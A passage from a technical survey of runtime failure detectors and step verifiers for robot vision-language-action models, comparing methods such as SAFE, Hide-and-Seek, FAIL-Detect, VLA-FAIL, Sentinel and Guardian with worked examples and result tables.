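The other reply to the objection is to score the predicted result instead of the movement. UPS does this, and it needed far fewer interventions than a trigger based on disagreement between movements. Scoring the result also makes the wrong burner detectable, because the predicted result can conflict with the instruction even when the model is confident in the movement. But prediction takes time, and within a half-second chunk the robot may only have time for a score that needs no extra computation, such as denoising acceleration. The software could run the slower prediction only when that score is high or the next movement can't be undone, though it would still miss confident mistakes in reversible movements.

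## Failure detectors that read the model's internal states

Scores computed from the proposed movement did not flag the wrong burner because the movement looked normal. They fail in a similar way when a robot closes its gripper beside a bowl and carries on to the microwave without it. The arm moves smoothly, and only the camera images show that the gripper is empty. The action model processes those images, so its internal features, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, may differ from those of a successful attempt even when its output does not.

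The network's shape allows its internal features to differ even when the resulting movement is the same. Suppose the last layer turns 1,000 features into the seven numbers that specify a movement by taking weighted sums. The features can change in at least 993 independent directions without affecting those numbers. A detector that reads the features before this layer can therefore use information that the movement doesn't contain, although only experiments can show whether that information helps to predict failure.

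### A failure score from the last layer

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) first plotted the features of π0-FAST on the long LIBERO tasks, placing similar features close together. In failed attempts, the features ended up in the same region whatever the task. In one attempt, they entered this region only when the robot dropped a pot. The pattern was weaker in other models. OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters, often because the robot had frozen in one position, and on a real arm the successes and failures overlapped.

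Their detector, also called SAFE, takes a list of features $e_k$ each time the action model runs. A small network $g$ turns the list into one number, the function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the software keeps a running total:

$$s_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma\bigl(g(e_k)\bigr).$$

Ten readings of 0.1 give a total of 1, and five more readings of 0.9 raise it to 5.5. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 directly.

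Both versions learn from recorded attempts, each with a single label of success or failure. Training pushes the score up throughout failed attempts and down throughout successful ones. Training usually takes less than a minute, and the finished detector adds less than a millisecond to each run of the action model.

### A threshold that changes during the task

SAFE's running total also grows in successful attempts. A fixed threshold would have to be high enough for the end of a good attempt, which makes it too high to catch an early failure. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that varies over the course of the task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe the method, called functional conformal prediction:

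1. The software splits a set of recorded successes into two groups. It averages the scores of the first group at each time $t$, which gives a curve $\mu_t$.
2. For each attempt in the second group, it finds the largest amount by which the score ever exceeds the curve, measured in units of a normal variation $w_t$.
3. It picks a value $h$ that is at least as large as this excess in all but a share $\alpha$ of the attempts.
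4. The threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,w_t$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that successful attempts average a score of 1 at the tenth reading and 4 at the fortieth, and that $h\,w_t$ is always 1.5. The threshold is then 2.5 at the tenth reading and 5.5 at the fortieth. A failing attempt that scores 3 at the tenth reading triggers an alarm immediately, but with a fixed threshold of 5.5 it would continue.

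Because the second step uses the worst moment of each attempt, the guarantee covers the whole attempt, much as KnowNo's covers a whole plan. A new successful attempt under the same conditions stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This limits false alarms but not how many failures the detector misses.

A threshold on single steps gives much weaker protection against false alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple probe on OpenVLA's activations, recorded while a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. The probe distinguished the last steps before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They set the threshold so that 95% of single steps in undisturbed episodes fell below it, which leaves about 15 steps above it in a 300-step episode. The probe gave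 an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes.

The high AUROC was also measured on the same tasks and starting scenes as the training data. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

A time-varying threshold has its own weakness, because it assumes that attempts proceed at roughly the same pace. If the robot takes unusually long to open the microwave, the software compares the robot grasping the bowl with other attempts in which it was already closing the door by that time.

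### Tests on tasks absent from training

Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of training: 3 of the 10 long LIBERO tasks, 1 of 4 for each of two robots in the SimplerEnv simulator, and 3 of 13 on a real arm. The table shows AUROC for the running-total version. The last column shows the best alternative for each row, a choice that slightly favors the alternatives.

| Action model and test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best alternative, new tasks |
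|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks across the simulated tests, and the best single alternative averaged 0.74. That alternative also used internal features, which it compared with stored features from past successes and failures. Token probabilities did much worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.54 for OpenVLA on new tasks. The internal features seem to contain information that the output probabilities lack.

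The most worrying result is the AUROC of 0.64 on the real arm. That is too low for a useful stop signal, because any threshold that caught most failures would also interrupt many successful runs. Gu and colleagues suggest that their real tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common.

They also cut all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest one. LIBERO ends an attempt when it succeeds, while failures run until the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would otherwise get a perfect score.

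Gu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks, so the conformal guarantee on false alarms did not cover new ones. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the limit in three of the five tests.

### Finding the failure when only the outcome is known

SAFE's labels are crude because they mark every reading in a failed attempt as bad. If the first mistake comes at the 71st of 100 readings, 70 good readings are mislabelled. A person could mark the mistake by hand, but this is as slow as the chunk-by-chunk labelling for INSIGHT. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train an LSTM to locate the failure using only the attempt's outcome as a label.

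Their first training rule assumes that a failed attempt contains at least one moment that looks worse than anything in a successful attempt. For each pair of a failure and a success, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{between}}=\max\Bigl(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Bigr),$$

where $m$ is the gap that the training aims for. If the failure peaks at 0.6, the success peaks at 0.3 and $m$ is 1, the penalty is 0.7. Only the two peaks matter, so the rule does not force the score up during the good part of a failed attempt.

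The second rule compares scores within each failed attempt. It takes the largest jump in the score as the start of the failure and requires the average score from that point on to exceed the average before it by a set margin. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the largest jump comes at the fourth score. The average is 0.13 before the jump and 0.70 from the jump on, so a margin of 0.5 gives no penalty.

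Park, Li and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 50%. With OpenVLA, the first rule alone reached 82.5%, the second alone 57.9%, and both together 84.3%. The second rule depends on the first because an untrained score can jump at any point. With the other settings unchanged, labelling every moment with the final outcome lowered balanced accuracy by 19.4 percentage points for OpenVLA and 18.6 for π0.

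The second rule assumes that a failure lasts once it has started. But if a robot drops a bowl, picks it up again and later runs out of time, the largest jump may mark the drop instead of the cause of the delay.

Park, Li and colleagues also ran SAFE and two distance-based methods, described below, on the same attempts. They set the thresholds for false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25% and averaged the results. This is balanced accuracy on tasks absent from training:

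| Test | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE | logpZO | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 83.4% | 77.5% | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| π0, LIBERO | 89.2% | 80.1% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulator | 71.3% | 64.1% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 91.4% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, real arm in a toy kitchen | 97.2% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 63.0% |

Hide-and-Seek outperformed SAFE by 6 to 12 percentage points. Hide-and-Seek's own developers made the comparison, but the advantage appears in every row, and the test of uniform labels offers a plausible reason for it. A general vision-language model judging the video frames reached 71.2% with OpenVLA and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, compared with about a millisecond for Hide-and-Seek.

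### Detectors trained only on successes

Several detectors don't need recorded failures. They learn only what success looks like and treat departures from it as a warning. They differ in what counts as a departure.

#### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues tested nine such scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect, using small diffusion and flow-matching policies that each learned a single task. Their own score, logpZO, did best overall. It uses a flow-matching network $f$ that learns to turn observations from successful attempts into random noise. Each observation $O$ combines image features from the policy with the robot's joint state. The software takes one step towards noise and measures the size of the result:

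$$Z=O+f(O),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert Z\rVert^2 .$$

Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a low probability under the successful data. The single step allows a simpler explanation. An observation doesn't determine which noise sample training will pair with it, so the network's best prediction leads to the average noise, which is zero. A well-trained network therefore gives familiar observations a score near zero. For unfamiliar observations, its prediction can be far off, which produces a high score.

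Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these averages use the best of the tested scores in each case. An engineer has to choose one score in advance, so accuracy in practice will probably be somewhat lower.

#### VLA-FAIL

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two checks. The first measures how far the last-layer features $z$ lie from their average $\mu$ in the training data:

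$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A reading two units above average on both has a $D^2$ of 4.2. A reading two units above average on one and two units below on the other has a $D^2$ of 80, because the features rarely move in opposite directions.

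VLA-FAIL computes a separate distance for each action in the chunk and uses the largest. In a flow-matching model, the features also depend on the random starting noise, so VLA-FAIL reads them with the same noise every time. Seligmann and colleagues tested the effect of varying the noise on random network distillation, the method behind CURE's unfamiliarity score. With π0.5, the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

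The second check uses the model's outputs instead of its features. When the robot carries out only the first part of each chunk, the unused part overlaps with the start of the next chunk. The score rises if the planned actions for the same moments keep changing from chunk to chunk. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either check exceeds its threshold, and the two checks together add about one millisecond to π0.5's computing time.

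The next table shows the results with π0.5 on five real tasks, with a false-alarm limit of 5% for each check. It omits a sixth task, with cups, because the published figures for that task are identical for two different action models, which looks like a copying error.

| Task | Failures caught by feature distance | Failures caught by overlap | Failures caught by either | False alarms from either |
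|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3% | 82% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| Stacking | 53% | 35% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The small calibration set of 20 successes partly explains the very low values. The conformal rank is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20, so the highest score in the set becomes the threshold. A single success with an unusually high score can then make the detector miss nearly every failure. The test sets were also small. In the stacking task, the reported accuracy implies that only about nine successes remained for measuring false alarms.

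The two checks catch different failures. Seligmann and colleagues found that the overlap check worked well when the robot made jerky movements. The feature distance check tended to do better when the robot repeated the same action endlessly or fell back on a default movement.

#### VLAConf

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often successful demonstrations contained situations similar to the robot's current one. The method assigns each recorded moment a random list of +1s and −1s, with both values equally likely, and trains a network to predict the list from the action model's features. If $n$ moments have the same features, the network's best prediction is the average of their lists. The expected square of each entry in that average is $1/n$, which is 0.25 for four moments and 0.01 for a hundred. Predictions far from zero therefore indicate a situation that was rare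 in the demonstrations.

The network also receives the current time step, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after the lift. A final stage converts the score into a probability of success using a small set of labelled successes and failures, so VLAConf does need some failures, though not to train its main network.

### Unfamiliar scenes that end well

All these methods assume that a robot is more likely to fail in situations unlike those in the successful data. Xu and colleagues tested this with a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels. Given a green towel, it still succeeded in 52% of attempts with a diffusion policy and in 76% with a flow-matching policy. In another test, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula. With thresholds from familiar scenes, most scores flagged too many attempts in the changed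 scenes, in some cases including nearly every success.

Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed scene helped, but a robot new to a kitchen has no such runs. Xu and colleagues also note that many successful runs in the changed scenes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Even so, users would soon switch off a detector that stopped the robot every time because a towel was an unfamiliar colour.

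Converting the score into a probability does not solve the problem, because the conversion in VLAConf preserves the order of the scores. If a harmless green towel looks less familiar than a bowl that is slipping from the gripper, the towel will still get the lower probability of success. Huang and colleagues found that handing control to an expert when the probability was low raised success on LIBERO-Goal compared with no help. But an expert who does better than the robot would raise success even if the requests for help came at random, so a comparison with random requests would test the detector better.

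Seligmann and colleagues note that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because the model's features and the robot's movements remain consistent.

One possible remedy is to check both whether the observation is unfamiliar and whether the model is uncertain about the movement. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses random network distillation to detect unfamiliar observations and action-chunk entropy (ACE) to measure the spread among sampled action chunks. Neither method needs recorded failures. If an engineer requires both scores to be high, an unfamiliar green towel triggers no alarm as long as the sampled movements agree. However, the same rule would miss a failure in an unfamiliar scene if the sampled movements were consistent but wrong.

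### Which figures can be compared

The next table collects the main results for five detectors.

| Detector | Learns from | Detection | Timing of alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures | AUROC of 0.73–0.85 on new simulated tasks, 0.64 on a real arm | In simulation, often before a person would step in | Above the limit in three of five tests |
| Hide-and-Seek | Successes and failures | Balanced accuracy of 71–89% on new simulated tasks, 91–97% on a real arm | Close to the marked start of the failure | Limits of 15–25% |
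| FAIL-Detect | Successes | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots | On average, before a successful attempt would have ended | Limit of 5%, but nearly every success in some changed scenes |
| VLA-FAIL | Successes | 33–89% of π0.5's failures | Measured as a share of the attempt | 0–33% |
| Probe by Mahato and Ren | Steps labelled by time before failure | AUROC of 0.97 in matching scenes, 0.69 with a different disturbance | Within 15 steps of the logged failure | 3.3 warnings per undisturbed episode |

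The rows can't be ranked against each other because the metrics, tasks and action models differ. AUROC considers every possible threshold, while balanced accuracy depends on the chosen one. Results can differ even for the same detector on the same benchmark. For π0 on new LIBERO tasks, Gu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.73 for SAFE, while Park, Li and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 80.1%. The shortened attempts in the first study may explain part of this difference, since they remove the advantage of knowing how long an attempt has lasted.

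Comparisons within one study are safer, and the best one here tests Hide-and-Seek, SAFE and the two distance methods on the same attempts. It favours detectors that learn from failures. However, the distance methods also received features from failed attempts, so the test doesn't show how they perform with only features from successful attempts.

The number of recorded failures matters too. SAFE performed far worse than denoising acceleration in the real-robot tests by Rao and colleagues, where it had only six labelled attempts for training. An engineer with few recorded failures may get better results from a score that doesn't require them.

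### Whether the warning comes in time

A warning prevents harm only if the robot can still respond before the harm occurs. Published detection times rarely measure directly whether there was time to respond. Gu and colleagues asked a person to mark when they would have taken over from the robot. Park, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video. VLA-FAIL's timing measure combines detection time with precision over a range of thresholds and doesn't require choosing a moment of failure. The range is narrower for tasks with more failures, so those tasks automatically get lower values, which look better.

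In simulation, SAFE often raised an alarm before the time at which people had marked the failure. With a false-alarm limit of 15%, it flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so SAFE was probably responding to a difficult task or starting scene. Such a warning lets the robot ask for help before it touches anything, but it doesn't indicate what will go wrong. In two example failures on the real arm, one alarm came after the robot had frozen and the other after an object had slipped from the gripper.

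*ActProbe* (2026) is less favourable to SAFE and gives an example in which SAFE raised an alarm only when the failure occurred. ActProbe's detector reads the sequence of action chunks and raised alarms before the failures were visible. Its AUROC for early detection on new tasks was 9% higher than that of the comparison methods. Internal features therefore do not always give the earliest warning, even if they contain more information than the robot's movement.

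How early an alarm has to be depends on the kind of failure. If the robot freezes in front of the microwave, an alarm ten seconds later costs only time. If it drops a bowl from a height of 30 cm, the bowl lands after

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.3}{9.81}}\approx 0.25\text{ seconds}.$$

A robot that carries out half a second of movement per chunk may not compute any new features while a dropped bowl is falling. FAIL-Detect's score rose just as a part slipped from the gripper in one simulated test and just as a hammer fell in another, which is accurate but too late to prevent a breakage. The detector has to react to the poor grasp before the arm lifts the bowl. The robot could pause after closing its fingers and lift only if the score is below the threshold, which would give the detector at least one new reading while the bowl is still on the counter.

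## Checking the result of each step

The scores described so far all come from the robot's own models, so they can look normal while the task goes wrong. Software can also compare new camera images taken after a step with what the step should have achieved. After "pick up the bowl", for example, the bowl should be in the gripper and off the counter. Wen and colleagues' progress evaluator for Orchestra is similar, but it detects only that the scene resembles the end of a demonstration.

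### A missed grasp

Suppose the robot has opened the microwave and then closes its gripper just beside the bowl.

| Step | No check | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bowl | The gripper closes on air, and the software marks the step as done | New images show the bowl on the counter, so the robot tries again and lifts it |
| Put it inside | The empty gripper moves into the microwave and opens | The bowl goes in, and new images confirm it |
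| Close the door | The door closes on an empty microwave | The door closes on the bowl |

Both robots report that they have finished. Without a check, a mistake that lasted a second affects every later step, because the software wrongly records that the bowl is in the gripper and then that it is in the microwave. A single check after the third step would still catch the mistake, with one movement wasted. If the check came after the fourth step, the robot would also have to reopen the door.

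Simple sensor tests catch some of these errors. If a gripper's fingers close completely, they are probably not holding a bowl. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for simulated tasks of one to ten steps, includes a system called PSP-Agent. It uses a depth camera to test, for instance, whether a grasped object has left its starting position. A bowl that the gripper knocked aside would also pass this test. PSP-Agent still wrongly marked 16.2% of its steps as completed.

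Vision-language models can judge a wider range of results if the software prompts them at the right time and with the right kind of question. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), the software starts the check when the gripper and arm signals indicate a completed grasp or release. The question is about a state, such as whether a can is in the bin, because a single image can't show whether the robot put it there.

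### A fast test paired with a slow one

Some failures need attention before the step ends. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, describe Sentinel, an early system for this that runs two monitors in parallel on a diffusion policy.

The fast monitor detects erratic movement. Like VLA-FAIL's overlap check, it compares what successive action chunks plan for the same moments. Sentinel samples many chunks each time and measures the distance $D$ between the old and new sets of plans. It then adds up the distances:

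$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} D\bigl(P_i^{\text{old}},\,P_i^{\text{new}}\bigr).$$

Comparing whole distributions helps when the bowl has two good rims. If half the samples go to each rim both times, the distance between the distributions is close to zero, even though two single samples might go to opposite rims. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

The slow monitor detects a lack of progress. A vision-language model receives the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to stop a collision but fast enough to detect a robot that has stalled or is drifting away from its task.

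| Test | Measure | Fast monitor | GPT-4o on video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated, mostly erratic failures) | Failures detected | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| | False alarms | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Failures detected | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| | False alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% |

In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed by not making progress, the fast monitor alone detected 44% of failures, while the two monitors together detected 93%. The fast monitor can miss a robot that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because the robot's action chunks still agree. *RESETTLE* (2026) reports the same weakness in a monitor based on disagreement between sampled actions. That monitor missed a robot that placed butter outside the basket and another that kept going after its bowl had caught on a drawer.

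The slow monitor needed video. When GPT-4o received only one image, it classified every box-closing attempt as a failure, including the successful ones.

The chair test had only ten successes and ten failures, and the fast monitor's threshold came from ten other successful runs. With only ten runs to set the threshold, the lowest false-alarm limit that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Sentinel also detects failures only as they happen, not in advance.

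### Training a verifier on generated failures

General vision-language models are trained on few examples of robots failing, and robot datasets contain mostly successes. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) therefore automatically turned successful demonstrations into failures. Their dataset balances successes and failures and has over 36,000 examples, about 31,000 of them for training.

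The simulated failures in the training data were made by changing the robot's movement so that it missed the object, left the gripper open, took the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place. The movement in recordings of real robots couldn't be changed, so the description was changed instead. For example, a video of a robot putting a spoon beside a pot becomes a failure if the instruction says "in the pot". In other examples, the final image was replaced with the first one, as if nothing had happened. The training data therefore contain no real robot missing a grasp. Planning errors were made by removing, reordering or contradicting steps, or by naming the wrong object or destination.

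The resulting model, Guardian, checks a plan against the first image and checks a finished step against images from before and after it. The table shows how often Guardian correctly classified successes and failures on three sets of real recordings it was not trained on.

| Test set | Examples | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, finished steps | 153 | 86% | 80% |
| UR5-Fail, finished steps | 140 | 77% | 77% |
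| RoboVQA, finished steps | 357 | 85% | 79% |
| RoboFail, plans | 30 | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 140 | 89% | 85% |

The gap on the RoboFail plans is one plan out of 30. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how Guardian compares with current general models.

How far to trust Guardian's checks depends on the type of failure. Across four test sets, including held-out generated data, Guardian recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones. It detected 96% of cases in which nothing had changed and 89% of imprecise grasps or pushes, but only 61% of cases in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. It would probably detect that the bowl was still on the counter, but it might miss that the bowl was on top of the microwave instead of inside. When checking plans, Guardian recognised 92% of valid ones and 85% of faulty ones. The plan error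 it detected least often, at 63%, was a step that named the wrong object.

Pacaud and colleagues traced most of Guardian's mistakes to perception. A person read 300 of its written explanations and found that the verdict always matched the reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, the first error was usually a false description of the images. In one case, Guardian judged that the robot had grasped a plate when it had not. Accuracy on finished steps was 72% with one camera view and 83% with several. A check with written reasoning takes 4.3 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a direct answer, so it is practical at a hand-off but too slow within a chunk.

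A poor verifier can do more harm than good. Pacaud and colleagues ran three tasks on a real robot arm, each 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times while a person moved or swapped objects.

| Verifier | Normal conditions | Disturbed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same base model, no training on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

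The untrained verifier helped when something had gone wrong, but under normal conditions it seems to have interrupted too many good attempts. An engineer who tests a verifier only on disturbed scenes would miss this problem.

### Monitoring progress while the step runs

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) checks the robot's progress throughout the task instead of at the end of each step. It was trained to output the current phase, such as "pick" or "place", the probability that the robot has failed, and the probability that the task is complete. It uses only the instruction and recent camera images, so it works with any action model.

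Labelling videos frame by frame is slow, so training starts with 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The network learns to predict the features of future images from the present images and the robot's commands, and so learns what normally follows an action. A second stage uses a small number of labelled episodes. With 52 of them, the monitor identified the correct phase 93.1% of the time, and 100 episodes raised this only to 93.6%. Failure detection improved much more, with average precision, which summarises how many alarms are justified across all thresholds, rising from 46% to 72%. Phases appear in every recording but failures are rare, so an engineer who can label only a few episodes should probably prioritise labelling failures.

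The monitor's output also has to be stable. If the predicted phase flickers between "pick" and "place", the planner receives contradictory reports about the same scene. Ajith and colleagues penalized both this flicker and disagreement between overlapping stretches of video, and supervised every moment in a stretch rather than just the last. In a test on a plain vision-language model, these changes together cut false phase switches from 15.2% to 5.0%.

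| Closed-loop test | Failures detected | Successful recoveries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing reels, real robot | 15 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 35 of 40 |
| Sorting tools, simulated | 11 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 39 of 40 |

The three missed failures and two failed recoveries on the real robot would account for all five incomplete tasks. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries in 80 trials, although the true rate could still be nearly 4% per trial. Each prediction takes about 0.2 seconds, so the monitor can make several during a grasp.

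*LM-X* instead builds the monitor into the action model, which predicts the variance of its own movements, its progress and the next event. The training target for progress is minus the number of time steps left until success, with a large extra penalty if the attempt ends in failure. For example, a state 100 steps before success has a target of −100, while a state 100 steps before failure might have a target of −600. To learn the difference, the model trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts.

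On seven real tasks, predicted and actual progress had an average rank correlation of 0.91. A score that simply rose with time would also correlate well with actual progress whenever an attempt went smoothly. One sorting episode is better evidence that the score tracks progress, because the score dropped as soon as the robot abandoned a yellow object it had been reaching for.

The next event, a predicted movement towards a meaningful point such as the gripper closing on an object, could help diagnose a mistake. When the correct target is a plastic bowl, a predicted movement towards a metal bowl probably means the model has chosen the wrong target. If the predicted movement leads to the plastic bowl but the current chunk of actions goes elsewhere, the problem is more likely in the execution. *LM-X* presents these interpretations as hypotheses that still need intervention tests.

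The software issues an early warning when it detects a sharp, sustained rise in the predicted variance. With a threshold that flagged 10% of successful attempts, warnings came an average of 1.54 seconds before the labelled start of the failure. That could be enough time to stop an arm before it lifts a badly gripped bowl, but nobody has yet tested whether LM-X can use the warning to recover. A built-in monitor shares its image features with the part that generates movements, so if those features fail to distinguish two bowls, the movement and the progress score may both be wrong. This is a reason to prefer a separate monitor, such as RoboMonitor, for the final check.

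### When new wording changes the verdict

A monitor based on a vision-language model can make errors unrelated to the scene. *RoboReward* (2026) shows some obvious errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google built for robotics. Scoring attempts to open a drawer, the model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested whether a model's verdict on a robot's success depends on how the task is phrased. They took 2,390 recordings of real robots and wrote about nine equivalent descriptions of each task. Some replaced single words, some rearranged the sentence, and some switched between describing the action and describing the goal. Three language models removed any rewrite that might have changed the meaning. The tested models then scored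 each recording from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 count as failure and 4 and 5 as success.

| Model | Contradictory verdicts, words replaced | Contradictory verdicts, action and goal exchanged | Single rewrites that flipped the verdict, action and goal exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 9% | 5% |

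The first two columns count recordings for which at least one description led to "success" and another to "failure". This is a strict test because every extra description adds another chance of a contradiction. The last column is closer to the actual risk for a robot that uses one wording per step. A 10% chance of a different verdict is still high for a check that decides whether the plan continues.

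Larger models in the same family were not more stable, and written reasoning helped some models and hurt others. RoboReward 4B is much smaller than most of the general models, but it learned from robot recordings with progress labels, which seems to matter more than size. Models that rarely contradict themselves can still be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were fairly consistent but off by about one point on average.

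The problem can arise even if no user rewords the step, because a planner may write "put the bowl in the microwave" on one run and "the bowl should be inside the microwave" on the next. Averaging the scores for several wordings can reduce the effect, though each wording needs another call to the model. An engineer can also convert every step to a fixed template before the check and measure the error rate with that template. Training with a penalty for inconsistent scores cut contradictions in a small model from 20% to 6% on the hardest rewrites. Some of that gain may come from the labelled training, since RoboReward reached 9% without the penalty.

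### Mistaken "done" and mistaken "not done"

A verifier can accept an unfinished step or reject a finished one. The first mistake gives the rest of the plan a false premise, while the second usually costs the time for another attempt. A simple model shows how the two trade off. Let the arm complete a step with probability $p$, and let the verifier accept a finished step with probability $r$ and an unfinished one with probability $f$. If the robot repeats the step until the verifier accepts it, the probability that an accepted step is really done is

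$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f},$$

and the average number of attempts per step is $1/(p\,r+(1-p)\,f)$. The next table uses $p = 0.85$ and published values of $r$ and $f$. The values for the general models come from *LADDER*, which tested them on images of finished and unfinished steps.

| Verifier | Accepts finished steps | Accepts unfinished steps | Four-step jobs really done | Attempts per step |
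|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (always) | (always) | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68% | 66% | 53% | 1.5 |
| Guardian | 91% | 24% | 83% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 14% | 88% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59% | 3% | 96% | 2.0 |

Guardian's rates come from different images, so its row can't be used to rank it against the others. Among the general models, Gemini 3.7 Flash rejects four in ten finished steps and still gives the best result, because it almost never accepts an unfinished one. Qwen3-VL-2B accepts finished and unfinished steps about equally often and does almost nothing except add extra attempts.

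The model relies on two assumptions that are not quite true: every attempt starts from an equivalent scene, and the verifier's errors are independent. If poor lighting makes a verifier reject a finished step once, it may reject the same step every time, and the robot will repeat it until time runs out. Repeating a step can also undo it, as when pressing a button a second time switches the microwave off.

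*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* examined how a success detector's errors affect the whole system. The detector was still a good way to decide when to end a step with a moderate error rate, but a high error rate reduced performance significantly.

In the full-system results in *LADDER*, systems that moved on without checking lost 33 to 43% of all steps because they left a step unfinished and never returned to it. A verifier cut this to 3.4%, but task success rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%. Even a perfect verifier with access to the simulator's state reached 29.6%. The action model often couldn't do the step at all, so the robot kept retrying it and never got to the later ones. A limit on retries, followed by a new plan or a call for help, would at least stop the robot from spending the rest of its time on a step it can't do.

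### Steps that cannot be undone

Checking a step's result is useful only if the robot can still repair it. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) distinguishes failures after which the robot can simply retry the step from those where it first has to restore an object, its own position or the scene. The robot can't repair some results at all, such as salted soup, a sliced tomato or a broken bowl.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) bases a rule on this difference for what the robot must know before it acts. A precondition is anything that must be true for the step to make sense.

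| What the robot knows about a precondition | Reversible step | Irreversible step |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as true | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Not verified | Go ahead and find out | Wait and verify it first |
| Known to be false | Do not start | Do not start |

A robot may reach into the cupboard where it last recorded a bowl without checking first, because it loses only a few seconds if the shelf is empty. Before pouring soup, it has to verify that the bowl is upright, empty and under the pot. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that laboratory robots confirm a reagent's identity while they can still correct a mistake.

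Many steps fall between the two classes. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) measures the cost of undoing an action with an uncertain outcome. If no plan can reverse the worst outcome at an acceptable cost, the software can ask a person before acting. In its example, a shopping program may add an item to the basket but needs approval to place an order with an expensive returns process. By this standard, lifting an empty plastic bowl is easy to reverse, but lifting a full glass one is not, because in the worst outcome the robot drops it.

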